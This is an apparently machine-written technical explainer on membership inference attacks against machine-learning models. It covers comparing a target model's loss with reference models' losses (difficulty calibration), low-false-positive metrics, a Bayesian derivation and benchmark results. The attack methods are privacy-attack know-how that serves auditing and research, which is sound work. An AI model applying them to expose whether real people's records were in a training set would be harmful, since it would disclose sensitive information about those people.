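# Detecting training data by comparing a model's loss with that of reference models

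## Membership inference and why a low loss is weak evidence

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular example was in a machine-learning model's training data. The person making the attempt has the example, perhaps a medical record or a photograph, and some access to the trained model, often only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Researchers call this an attack even when a company runs it on its own model. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to genetics. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, and institutions became more cautious about releasing such data.

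Membership matters most when being in the dataset is itself sensitive information. Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders query it. Anyone who establishes that a certain man's record was in the training set learns that he has, or had, cancer, even if the model never outputs any of the record. The attacker must already have the record, or enough of it to submit to the model, which limits who can try. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that these attacks threaten many people in practice, but accept that membership alone can be a disclosure when the whole dataset comes from, say, an addiction programme.

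Membership inference is a narrower concern than a model revealing things about people. A medical model may encode the fact that people with certain visible traits tend to carry a certain genetic risk. That fact applies to everyone with those traits, including people who never shared their data, and no one can build a useful model that hides it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) therefore asked only what extra risk a person takes by allowing their own record into the training set.

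Auditors also use membership inference to measure leakage. If an outsider can tell members of the training set from non-members, the model has retained something about individual examples, so a successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), recommends empirical audits as a complement to theoretical privacy guarantees and names membership inference as one way to run them. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's audit tool, which runs membership inference alongside attacks that try to recover the training data itself.

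In Europe, the result can matter legally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge case by case. The French regulator, the CNIL, lists membership inference among the tests a developer can run to determine whether a model is anonymous. Its guidance, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), gives the example of a network that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use, where only a few homes in the training data own a certain appliance. If the network is much more confident about those homes than about other owners of the appliance, an outsider can tell which households were in the training data. The CNIL adds that a model's resistance to one kind of attack does not prove that it resists another. A failed attack in an audit may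 mean only that the attack was poor.

### What training leaves behind

Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each of which reduces a number called the loss on some of the training examples. A classifier divides probability among a fixed set of labels, and its loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

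Examples in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. The target model is the model whose training set is in question. Training lowers the loss on members directly, and on non-members only as far as they resemble members, so the average loss is lower on members. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the generalisation gap as the expected loss on a fresh example from the population minus the expected loss on an example from the training set. A model with a large gap is overfitted, and overfitted models are easier to attack.

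On average, a low loss is a sign that an example was in the training data. But an attacker has to judge a single example, and the average is a bad guide for that.

### The guessing game

Researchers compare attacks using a game between a challenger and an attacker, an idea borrowed from cryptography. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version, adapted from Yeom and colleagues.

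1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same population, making sure that it is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands over the example with its correct label. The attacker may query the model and may also draw more data from the population.
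4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so the example alone gives the attacker essentially no information about membership, and any success rate above one half must come from access to the model. If the two groups came from different sources, an attacker could tell them apart by style without querying the model. The attacker can also draw more data from the population, which matters a good deal because they can use it to train models of their own.

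The game needs a challenger who knows whether an example was in the training data, which a real attacker can never check. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image generators, points out that nobody outside can observe membership for a model already in use, so researchers have to set up a case in which they know it by construction.

### Measuring success

Almost every attack gives each example a score and classifies the example as a member if the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack classifies as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

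Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the examples are members, or equivalently the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR. Random guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues instead report the TPR minus the FPR, which they call the attacker's advantage. This is the same quantity on another scale, so a balanced accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2.

Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing again gives 0.5.

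Accuracy and AUC share a defect, which Carlini and colleagues show with two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Out of a thousand people, attack A is right about one for certain and about 499.5 of the other 999 on average, for a total of 500.5. Attack B also averages 500.5, so the two have the same accuracy. Yet attack A completely exposes one person, while attack B is useless for learning about anyone in particular. AUC also fails to reflect this difference, since attack A's is barely above one half.

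Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the FPR at a very low value, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%, and reporting the TPR that the attack reaches there. Random guessing flags members and non-members at equal rates, so its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is also 0.1%. An attack with a TPR of 5% at that FPR identifies fifty times as many members as random guessing would.

This strictness is needed because in most real situations nearly everyone is a non-member. Suppose a city has 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the clinic's training set. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has a balanced accuracy of 60%, which is better than chance, but it would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct. An attack with a TPR of only 5% and an FPR of 0.1% would flag 50 members and 99 non-members. About two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong, so even 0.1%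 is not especially strict, but a flag would now raise the probability that someone is a member from 1% to about 34%.

For privacy, where the harm lies in a confident and correct claim about a person, the most relevant metric is the TPR at a low FPR. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends prioritizing few false negatives for someone who is cleaning a dataset or enforcing a copyright and would rather check some examples that weren't in the training data than miss one that was. It reserves balanced accuracy for cases where both errors are about equally serious.

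### One threshold for everything

In the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models, Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from those on non-members. The classifier was right more than 70% of the time when applied to a target trained on Texas hospital records.

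Yeom and colleagues then showed that an attack requiring very little computation could achieve most of this success. Their attack, the global loss threshold, submits the example to the target once, computes the loss, and labels the example a member if the loss is below one fixed value, for which they used the average loss on the training set. They tested it on three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). It found over 99% of the members in each, as the shadow-model attack had. Its precision, the share of examples labelled as members that really were members, was only a little lower.

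| Dataset | Precision, global loss threshold | Precision, shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

These results are impressive for an attack that needs one query and no extra training, but its false positive rates are high. Yeom and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, so a precision of 0.694 on CIFAR-10, with nearly every member found, means that the attack also misclassified about 44% of non-members. On MNIST it misclassified about 98% of them, so it labelled almost every example a member.

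Carlini and colleagues tested whether a very low loss is strong evidence of membership, given that a loss merely below the average is weak evidence. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on 25,000 images, using standard techniques to reduce overfitting, and kept another 25,000 images as non-members. The network correctly classified 100% of the training images and 92% of unseen images.

The global loss threshold reached a balanced accuracy of about 60% on this network. Carlini and colleagues then looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack's predictions of membership should be most reliable. It was correct for 48% of them. This was only 500 of 50,000 images, so the two-point shortfall from 50% may well be chance, but there is no sign that a very low loss is strong evidence of membership. The attack was reliable only in identifying non-members. All of the 1% of images with the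 highest loss were non-members, as it predicted.

At every FPR below 20%, the attack found no more members than random accusations would have, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%. The attack also failed at a low FPR on a network with a larger generalisation gap, a CIFAR-100 classifier that labelled 60% of unseen images correctly. Its balanced accuracy on that network was 78%, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was again 0.0%.

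Attacks A and B have rough counterparts in these experiments. An earlier attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual images. On CIFAR-10, its balanced accuracy was only 53.5%, but it found 2.2% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. The global loss threshold would rank higher by accuracy, even though it found no members at that FPR.

### Easy non-members

The two ends of the range behave so differently because examples differ in difficulty. An example's difficulty is the loss we would expect on it from a model that was not trained on it.

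In an example with invented numbers, one photograph shows an airliner against a clear sky, and the network's loss on it is 0.001 if it was in the training set and 0.002 if it wasn't. Another shows a truck half hidden by a tree, and the loss is 0.05 if it was in the training set and 3 if it wasn't. With a threshold of 0.01, the attacker calls the airliner a member and the truck a non-member whether or not they were in the training set. Raising the threshold to 0.1 gives the right answer for the truck in both cases. But any threshold high enough to identify the truck as a member also labels the airliner, like every other easy photograph, a member even if it was absent from the training set.

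The attack succeeds at identifying non-members because training drives the loss on nearly all members down to a small value. A loss of 3 is therefore strong evidence that the photograph was not in the training set. A loss of 0.002 could mean either that the photograph was in the training set or that it is easy to classify, and a global loss threshold cannot distinguish between the two.

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For single images, they plotted the losses from networks trained on the image against the losses from networks that were not. The two sets of losses were far apart for some images and overlapped heavily for others. Some images also had higher losses overall than others. Using a fixed threshold assumes that losses are on the same scale for every image and that training on an image always changes its loss by a similar amount.

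According to Watson and colleagues, some non-members look so much like members because they are over-represented in the population. If the training set holds hundreds of images of airliners against clear skies, a classifier will do well on the next one without having trained on it. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same problem in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In these models too, an easy non-member often has a lower loss than a difficult member.

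Because some classes are harder than others, Carlini and colleagues tried setting a separate threshold for each class. This raised the AUC on the two CIFAR datasets by 2% but did not improve the TPR at low FPRs. The attacker also needs to distinguish between images within a class, such as the airliner and a blurred, badly cropped aeroplane, and a per-class threshold treats these the same.

Using shadow models does not solve the problem alone. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran Shokri and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, it found 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, hardly better than guessing despite the extra computation. The attack's classifier receives the target model's output and the correct label, but no information about how hard that particular image is to classify.

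*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) treats a loss as evidence of membership only in comparison with what is normal for that example. The attacker cannot learn what is normal from the target model alone, because it was trained either with the example or without it, and the attacker sees only one of the two outcomes. An attacker with similar data can instead train reference models, which are shadow models whose training data leaves out the example, and measure their loss on it. On the airliner, the reference models would have a loss of about 0.002, close to the target's whether or not the target trained on it. On the truck, they would have a loss of about 3, so a target loss of 0.05 would be very hard to explain by anything except membership.

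## The loss gap score, step by step

One subtraction turns the comparison with reference models into a score. The loss gap is the average loss of the reference models on an example minus the target model's loss on it:

$$\text{gap}(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\phi_k,z)-\ell(\theta,z)$$

$z$ is the example with its correct label, $\theta$ is the target model, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_K$ are the $K$ reference models, and $\ell$ is the loss. A large positive gap means the target has a much lower loss on the example than similar models that never trained on it, which suggests that the target did train on it.

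Watson and colleagues call the general method difficulty calibration. They use the negative of the loss as the target's score and subtract the references' average score, which gives the same number. They point out that Long and colleagues had already looked for examples on which the target's loss differed most from that of reference models.

### The procedure

1. Collect data from the same population as the target's training data, and remove the example in question if it is there.
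2. Train one or more reference models on this data, copying the target's architecture and training settings as far as possible.
3. Submit the example to each reference model, compute the loss from the probability it gives to the correct label, and average the losses.
4. Submit the example to the target and compute its loss in the same way.
5. Subtract the target's loss from the average.
6. Call the example a member if the result is above a threshold.

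Step 2 takes nearly all of the computation, but the attacker does it only once. The attacker can reuse the reference models for any example that none of them trained on, and each further example takes only a few queries. Jebreel and colleagues rate the computational demands of the version with a single reference model as moderate, since the attacker trains one network comparable to the target and queries the target once per example.

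Step 6 is difficult because the attacker does not know in advance which threshold leads to which error rate. Watson and colleagues tested the attack on the attacker's own data. They split that data in half, treated one half as members and the other as non-members, and took the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. This threshold was often barely above zero, for example 0.0001. An attacker who wants few false positives needs a much higher threshold. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests finding it by first attacking a shadow model, where the attacker can count the false positives.

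### Two records

The following invented numbers show how the loss gap can reverse the verdict of a global loss threshold.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the correct label | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Target's loss | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| Reference models' probabilities | 0.99, 0.98, 0.985 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 |
| Reference models' losses | 0.010, 0.020, 0.015 | 1.609, 2.303, 1.897 |
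| Average reference loss | 0.015 | 1.936 |
| Loss gap | 0.005 | 1.580 |

A global loss threshold of 0.1 classifies A as a member and rejects B. No global threshold can select B alone, because any threshold above B's loss is also above A's. The loss gap reverses the ranking, and a threshold of 0.5 on the gap selects only B. The target model's loss is higher on B than on A, but its loss on B is far lower than that of models that never trained on B.

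For a classifier, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability for the correct label to the geometric mean of the reference models' probabilities for that label. For B, the ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.144, or about 4.9, so the gap is about 1.58.

A could have been in the training set despite its small gap. A loss cannot fall below zero, so the gap on an example cannot exceed the average reference loss, which is 0.015 for A. Even a target model that had memorised A perfectly would therefore get a low score on it. Using the loss gap helps avoid labelling easy non-members as members, but it also misses easy members. The choice of threshold still matters, since the 0.0001 that Watson and colleagues mention as a default would label both records as members.

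### The argument from Bayes' rule

Subtracting the average reference loss is intuitive, but an attacker could just as well divide by it or use the lowest reference loss. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives the best possible attack under certain assumptions about training, and the result is close to the loss gap.

They treat training as random. Two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and the assumption is that the probability density of ending with parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

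$$e^{-\frac{1}{T}\,(\text{total loss of }\theta\text{ on the training set})}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the outcome is. When $T$ is close to zero, training almost always ends at the parameters with the lowest total loss. When $T=1$, the formula gives the Bayesian posterior distribution.

Now take an example $z$ and hold the rest of the training set fixed. Let $p(\theta)$ be the density of the parameters when training uses only the rest. Adding $z$ to the training set adds $\ell(\theta,z)$ to the total loss, which multiplies the density by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$. The new density must still integrate to one, so it needs a divisor:

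$$\text{with } z:\ \ \frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}}{\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p(t)\,dt}\qquad\qquad \text{without } z:\ \ p(\theta)$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds that $z$ was a member, given the trained model, are the odds before looking at the model times the ratio of these two densities. The factor $p(\theta)$ cancels. Writing $\lambda$ for the prior probability of membership and taking logarithms gives

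$$\text{log-odds of membership}=\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+\frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}$$

$$\tau(z)=-T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,z)/T}\,p(t)\,dt$$

The quantity $\tau(z)$ is a threshold for this one example. If the target's loss equals $\tau(z)$, the model tells the attacker nothing beyond the prior. A lower loss is evidence for membership and a higher loss is evidence against it. (A later line of the paper prints the threshold without the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.)

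The integral is over models trained without $z$, and the reference models are a sample of these. An attacker can therefore estimate $\tau(z)$ by computing $e^{-\ell/T}$ for each reference model, averaging the results, taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-T$. This estimate is a soft minimum of the reference losses, which gives low losses more weight than high ones and approaches the lowest loss as $T$ shrinks.

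With $T=1$ the calculation is simple for a classifier, because $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability of the correct label. The calculation multiplies the prior odds of membership by the target's probability divided by the ordinary average of the references' probabilities. For record B this ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.15, or 4.67, which would raise a prior of 50% to 82%. For record A the ratio is 1.005, so a prior of 50% barely changes.

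In practice the attacker does not know the rest of the training set, so the exact answer is an average over all the possible sets. Sablayrolles and colleagues simplify this by assuming that $p$ is the same whatever the rest contains, which leaves one threshold per example. If they also assume that $\tau(z)$ is the same for every example, they get back the global loss threshold. Under these assumptions, it is the best attack when all examples are equally difficult.

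### A case that can be solved exactly

Sablayrolles and colleagues illustrate the per-example threshold with a very simple model. The data are points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance one in every dimension. Training consists of averaging the $n'$ training points to estimate the true mean $\mu$, and the loss on a point is half its squared distance from the estimate. Apart from a constant that is the same for all points, the threshold comes out as

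$$\tau(z)=\frac{n'}{2(n'+1)}\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2$$

A point's difficulty is its distance from the mean, or how unusual it is. In a simulation with 100 points in 2,000 dimensions, a per-example threshold separated members from non-members better than a global one.

When 100 points go into the estimate, the formulas give an average drop in loss of about 20 for each included point. But half the squared distance from the mean varies from point to point with a standard deviation of about 32, so a drop of 20 is hard to see in the raw loss. Subtracting $\tau(z)$ reduces the standard deviation to about 4.5, which makes a drop of 20 obvious.

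Real images are less convenient, because nobody has a formula for their difficulty. Reference models have to supply an estimate of it.

### The plain average overstates the evidence

The loss gap uses the average of the reference losses, whereas the Bayesian threshold is their soft minimum. The average is never smaller. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve $e^{-x}$ bends upwards, so the average of $e^{-x}$ over several values of $x$ is at least as large as $e^{-x}$ at their average. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-T$ reverses the inequality:

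$$\tau(z)\ \le\ \int \ell(t,z)\,p(t)\,dt$$

The two sides are equal only if all the reference losses are the same. Otherwise the plain loss gap is larger than the derived gap, and the error grows as the reference losses spread out.

For record B with $T=1$, the difference is small, with a gap of 1.54 using the soft minimum and 1.58 using the average. But suppose the target has a loss of 3 on a record C, and three reference models have losses of 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so the loss gap is 2, which would raise a prior of 50% to 88%. The soft minimum is 3.05, so the corrected gap is 0.05, which would raise the same prior to only 51%. The corrected result looks more sensible, since one of the three references had a lower loss on C than the target, even though that reference never trained on C.

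Sablayrolles and colleagues use the inequality to prove a kind of privacy guarantee. If the plain gap on an example is at most $\epsilon$, except in a fraction $\delta$ of the possible training sets, then the probability of membership is at most $\lambda+\epsilon/(4T)+\delta$. Under their assumptions, a small gap is therefore good evidence that the model reveals little about an example. A large gap is less conclusive, because part of it may come from disagreement among the reference models.

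### Doubts about the assumptions

Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can inspect the whole network should do no better than one who can only query it, because the parameters enter the final formula only through the loss on $z$. This conclusion depends on the assumed distribution over trained parameters, and there are good reasons to doubt that deep networks follow it.

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) disputes the assumption. One way to get this distribution is to add carefully designed Gaussian noise to each training step while shrinking the steps towards zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, does not do this. According to the paper's analysis, the outcome of ordinary training also depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss and on how far the parameters are from the optimum, so the best attack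 would need access to the parameters.

Another difficulty is that a trained network does not come with a value for the temperature $T$. An attacker can rank examples by the plain loss gap without knowing $T$, but needs $T$ to turn the gap into a probability or to compute the soft minimum.

Watson and colleagues present their score as an approximation to the same optimal attack, for an attacker who knows every training example except the one in question and trains the reference models on them. In their experiments, as in most real situations, the reference models train on different data. The derivation gives a good reason to compare the target's loss with reference losses and shows where the plain average goes wrong, but only experiments can determine how well the attack works on real networks.

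### The benchmark of Watson and colleagues

Watson and colleagues tested the loss gap on seven datasets, ranging in size from 155 records to ImageNet's 1,281,167 images. Three are tables of personal data: German Credit (loan applicants), Hepatitis (patients) and Adult (census records). For these, the target model was a small network with one hidden layer. The other four are image collections. The target was a small convolutional network for MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, and a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for ImageNet.

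Each dataset was split at random into a private set and a public set. The target model trained on half of the private set, and the other half served as non-members. The attacker could use only the public set, both to train the reference model and to choose the threshold. The main experiments used one reference model, with the same settings as the target. Each result is the average of five full runs with fresh random splits, or three for ImageNet.

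| Dataset | AUC, loss alone | AUC, loss gap | Accuracy, loss alone | Accuracy, loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.542 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 0.618 |
| Hepatitis | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| Adult | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.534 |
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

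The AUC rose on six of the seven datasets. The largest gain, on German Credit, is more than four times the largest standard deviation reported for that dataset (0.024). The gain on Hepatitis is less certain, since the standard deviation was as high as 0.034. On MNIST the AUC remained close to 0.5, so the attack was still not much better than guessing. On CIFAR-100 the raw loss already distinguished members from non-members very well, and calibration did not help.

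The claim in the paper's abstract of fewer false positives "without a loss in accuracy" is true on most of the datasets. But accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.2 on CIFAR-100, far more than the standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Using ten reference models instead of one did not restore the accuracy, which was 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.832 on CIFAR-100.

An appendix to the paper explains how accuracy can fall while the AUC rises, using an even simpler attack called the gap attack, which labels an example a member if the target classifies it correctly. The calibrated version also requires that the reference model gets it wrong. The two versions would be equally accurate if target and reference always agreed on non-members and the reference never succeeded on a member where the target failed. But on the CIFAR datasets, the target was right and the reference wrong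 on about 8–12% of non-members, because two networks make different mistakes. The calibrated attack wrongly labels all of these as members. The opposite case, where the target is wrong and the reference right, works in the calibrated attack's favour but affected only 0–2% of members. Together, these differences lowered the calibrated attack's accuracy by between 3 and 6 points.

But the examples that the loss gap flags are more often members. On CIFAR-10, calibration raised the AUC of the gap attack from 0.66 to 0.71 and had a similar effect on the loss-based attack. At low false positive rates on CIFAR-10, the raw loss was no better than guessing, while the loss gap identified a group of members with very high precision. High precision was still possible when Watson and colleagues removed members from the evaluation so that non-members outnumbered them.

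The method also works on some scores other than the loss. Calibration raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.678 to 0.787 when the score was the size of the loss gradient, which requires access to the parameters. But it lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.852 to 0.707 when the score was the target's confidence in its top label, whether or not that label was correct. The comparison needs the probability of the correct label, because two models can be equally confident in different labels. If the target gives a picture of a truck a 95% probability of being a truck, and the reference gives it a 95% probability of being a ship, the difference in confidence is zero but the difference in loss is large.

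### Why an earlier test found almost no benefit

Two years earlier, Sablayrolles and colleagues had tried a per-example threshold on CIFAR-10 and found that it helped little. Their target model was a small convolutional network trained on 15,000 images. They trained 30 shadow models, each on 15,000 images drawn from a pool of 30,000 that contained both the members and the non-members, so each image was in the training data of about 15 shadow models. They set each image's threshold at the loss that best separated the shadow models trained on it from the rest.

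The per-example threshold reached an accuracy of 77.6%, against 77.1% for a global loss threshold. This half-point gap overstates its advantage, because the thresholds were fitted on the same images under attack. On ImageNet, the paper used only the global threshold, which was right about 90% of the time for networks trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

They explain that images vary so much that the threshold is hard to estimate well. Their estimates also clustered tightly around one value, so subtracting them changed little. This clustering may be partly due to how they defined the threshold. The loss that best separates the two groups has to be low enough to exclude models trained without the image, and for most images, models trained with it have losses close to zero. The threshold can be far from the average reference loss, which the loss gap subtracts.

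The choice of metric probably matters more. The two papers' accuracy results are broadly consistent, since Watson and colleagues also saw no improvement on CIFAR-10. They found a benefit at low false positive rates, which Sablayrolles and colleagues did not report for this experiment.

A global threshold makes most of its mistakes on easy non-members, and a per-example threshold can correct few of them. The airliner against a clear sky has almost the same loss whether or not it was a member, and both values vary from one training run to the next, so no threshold reliably separates them. Calibration can still keep the airliner from ranking among the likeliest members, because its gap is close to zero in either case. Examples like the truck rank highest instead. This hardly affects accuracy, which counts every example equally, but it determines whether the attacker's most confident claims of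 membership are correct.

### Newer comparisons

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different network, VGG16, on four image datasets. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images, and SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. They gave a third of each dataset to the target model, a third to a shadow model and a third to four reference models. The table lists results for the attack on the raw loss, then for the calibrated attack of Watson and colleagues.

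| Dataset | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% → 1.4% | 0.643 → 0.629 | 64.1% → 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1% → 2.0% | 0.866 → 0.750 | 83.4% → 68.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.1% → 1.3% | 0.660 → 0.645 | 65.8% → 58.9% |
| SVHN | 0.1% → 1.2% | 0.552 → 0.566 | 55.8% → 53.4% |

On every dataset, the loss gap improves detection at a low FPR but lowers accuracy. The higher AUC that Watson and colleagues reported appears only on SVHN. That increase seems to depend on the networks and how the data is divided, so the reason to use the loss gap is its performance at a low FPR.

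Those results are still modest. A TPR of 1.4% is 14 times what guessing would achieve, but in the city of 100,000 people with 1,000 members, an attacker would correctly flag 14 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members.

To find out what goes wrong, He and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by the target's loss. Among images with a loss below 0.002, calibration worked as intended, and the highest scores now belonged to members. Among images with a loss above 1, which are rarely members, calibration did harm. It gave about half of the non-members in this group much higher scores, some above 7, because the reference models happened to do even worse on them than the target. Record C is an example. Part of the problem is chance, because the target's loss and the reference losses both vary between training runs, and their difference varies more than either. Poorly matched reference data can make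 the problem worse.

To address this, their attack, RAPID, feeds both the raw loss and the loss gap into a small neural network, which produces the final score. The attacker trains the network using a shadow model, whose members are known, so that it can learn to give less weight to a large gap when the target's own loss is high. On CIFAR-10, RAPID had a TPR of 5.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, an AUC of 0.776 and a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, better on all three measures than either the raw loss or the loss gap alone. The two evidently carry different information, so there is little reason to discard either.

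Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, returned to the Bayesian derivation instead. They note that the approximations of Sablayrolles and colleagues do worse than two later attacks, LiRA and RMIA. LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues, accounts for the spread of an example's losses, and RMIA compares the example with many others from the population. Lassila and colleagues' own attack, BASE, replaces the average loss with the soft minimum at $T=1$. It can use only reference models, or a mixture of shadow models, half of which trained on the example.

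They report that BASE matches or beats both LiRA and RMIA on images and on graph data such as citation networks. They also prove that BASE and RMIA rank all examples in the same order when one of RMIA's parameters is 1 and RMIA compares each example with the whole population. RMIA also has to query every model on those other examples, while BASE queries the models only on the example being tested. Replacing the average with the soft minimum is a small change, but it makes the loss gap one of the strongest known attacks, which suggests that the bias from Jensen's inequality matters in practice.

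*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* compares LiRA and RMIA with simple per-class thresholds on the target's output, which use no reference loss for the individual example. Its benchmark does not include the loss gap itself. On CIFAR-100, the per-class thresholds reached a balanced accuracy of about 82%, against 74% for LiRA and 75% for RMIA. At an FPR of 0.1%, RMIA had a TPR of 9.4%, slightly above the 8.9% of the per-class thresholds, and LiRA found only 2.5% of members. These results fit the usual pattern, but those on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, do not. There, the per-class thresholds found 6.4% of members at the same FPR, while LiRA and RMIA each found less than 1%.

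For these figures, the evaluator tuned each attack with the true membership labels, which helps a method that sets a separate threshold for each of a hundred classes. When the evaluator tuned on shadow models instead, as a real attacker would, the accuracy of the per-class thresholds on ImageNet-100 fell from 63% to 56%, below both LiRA and RMIA. On CIFAR-100 they still led, with 80%. Simple thresholds can therefore compete seriously on overall accuracy, and anyone who reports a gain from reference models should compare against them.

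Most of the evidence nevertheless supports using reference models where false accusations would do serious harm. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) repeats that attacks which correct for each record's normal score separate members from non-members better than a fixed threshold does, especially at low false positive rates (FPRs). It also warns that an FPR of 0.1% is an average over the population and may not hold for any one person, because the usual evaluation applies one cut-off to the corrected scores of all examples. The same is true of the loss gap. If the loss on someone's record varies widely from one training run to the next, the gap will exceed the cut-off by chance far more than 0.1% of the time.

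## Why overfitting widens the gap

The generalisation gap, which is large in an overfitted model, compares the model's loss on members and non-members, while the loss gap compares the target and reference models' losses on the same example. For members, the two gaps are equal on average. Watson and colleagues argue informally in an appendix that the reference model's loss on a member should behave like the target's loss on a non-member, because in both cases the example is from outside the model's training set. A short proof makes this exact.

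### Swapping one example

Yeom and colleagues start from the idea of stability. A training method is stable if a small change to the training data makes little difference to the model. Write $\theta_S$ for the model that the method produces from a training set $S$ of $n$ examples from some population. Pick one member $z_i$ at random, replace it with a fresh example from the same population, and call the new training set $S^{(i)}$. The method is on-average-replace-one stable, with a rate $\varepsilon(n)$ that shrinks as $n$ grows, if

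$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{S^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(\theta_S,z_i)\big]\le\varepsilon(n)$$

The average runs over the choice of training set, the choice of swapped example and its replacement, and the randomness of training.

The expression in brackets is the loss gap between the reference model $\theta_{S^{(i)}}$ and the target $\theta_S$ on $z_i$. The target trained on $z_i$, and the reference model trained on the same data without it. For the reference model, $z_i$ is an unseen example from the population, so the first term averages out to the training method's expected loss on unseen data. The second term averages out to the method's expected loss on training data, and the difference between these averages is the generalisation gap. Yeom and colleagues credit this equivalence between stability and generalisation to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

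A real attacker can't build $S^{(i)}$, because that would take the rest of the target's training set. But the proof needs only two things from the reference. It must have trained by the same method on $n$ examples from the same population, and $z_i$ must have played no part in the choice of those examples. A reference $\theta_R$ trained on a separate sample $R$ of the same size meets both conditions. So for members

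$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_R,z)-\ell(\theta_S,z)\big]=\text{generalisation gap}$$

and for non-members

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_R,z)-\ell(\theta_S,z)\big]=0$$

because a non-member is unseen by both models, and they have the same expected loss on unseen data. Using several references and averaging their losses changes neither result.

We can check this exactly in the simple model that estimates a mean from 100 points in 2,000 dimensions. Its average loss is 990 on points used in the estimate and 1,010 on other points, so the generalisation gap is 20. A reference estimate made from 100 different points has an average loss of 1,010 on both kinds of point. The average loss gap is therefore 20 for members and 0 for non-members. The generalisation gap in this model equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of training points, so using 200 training points would halve it.

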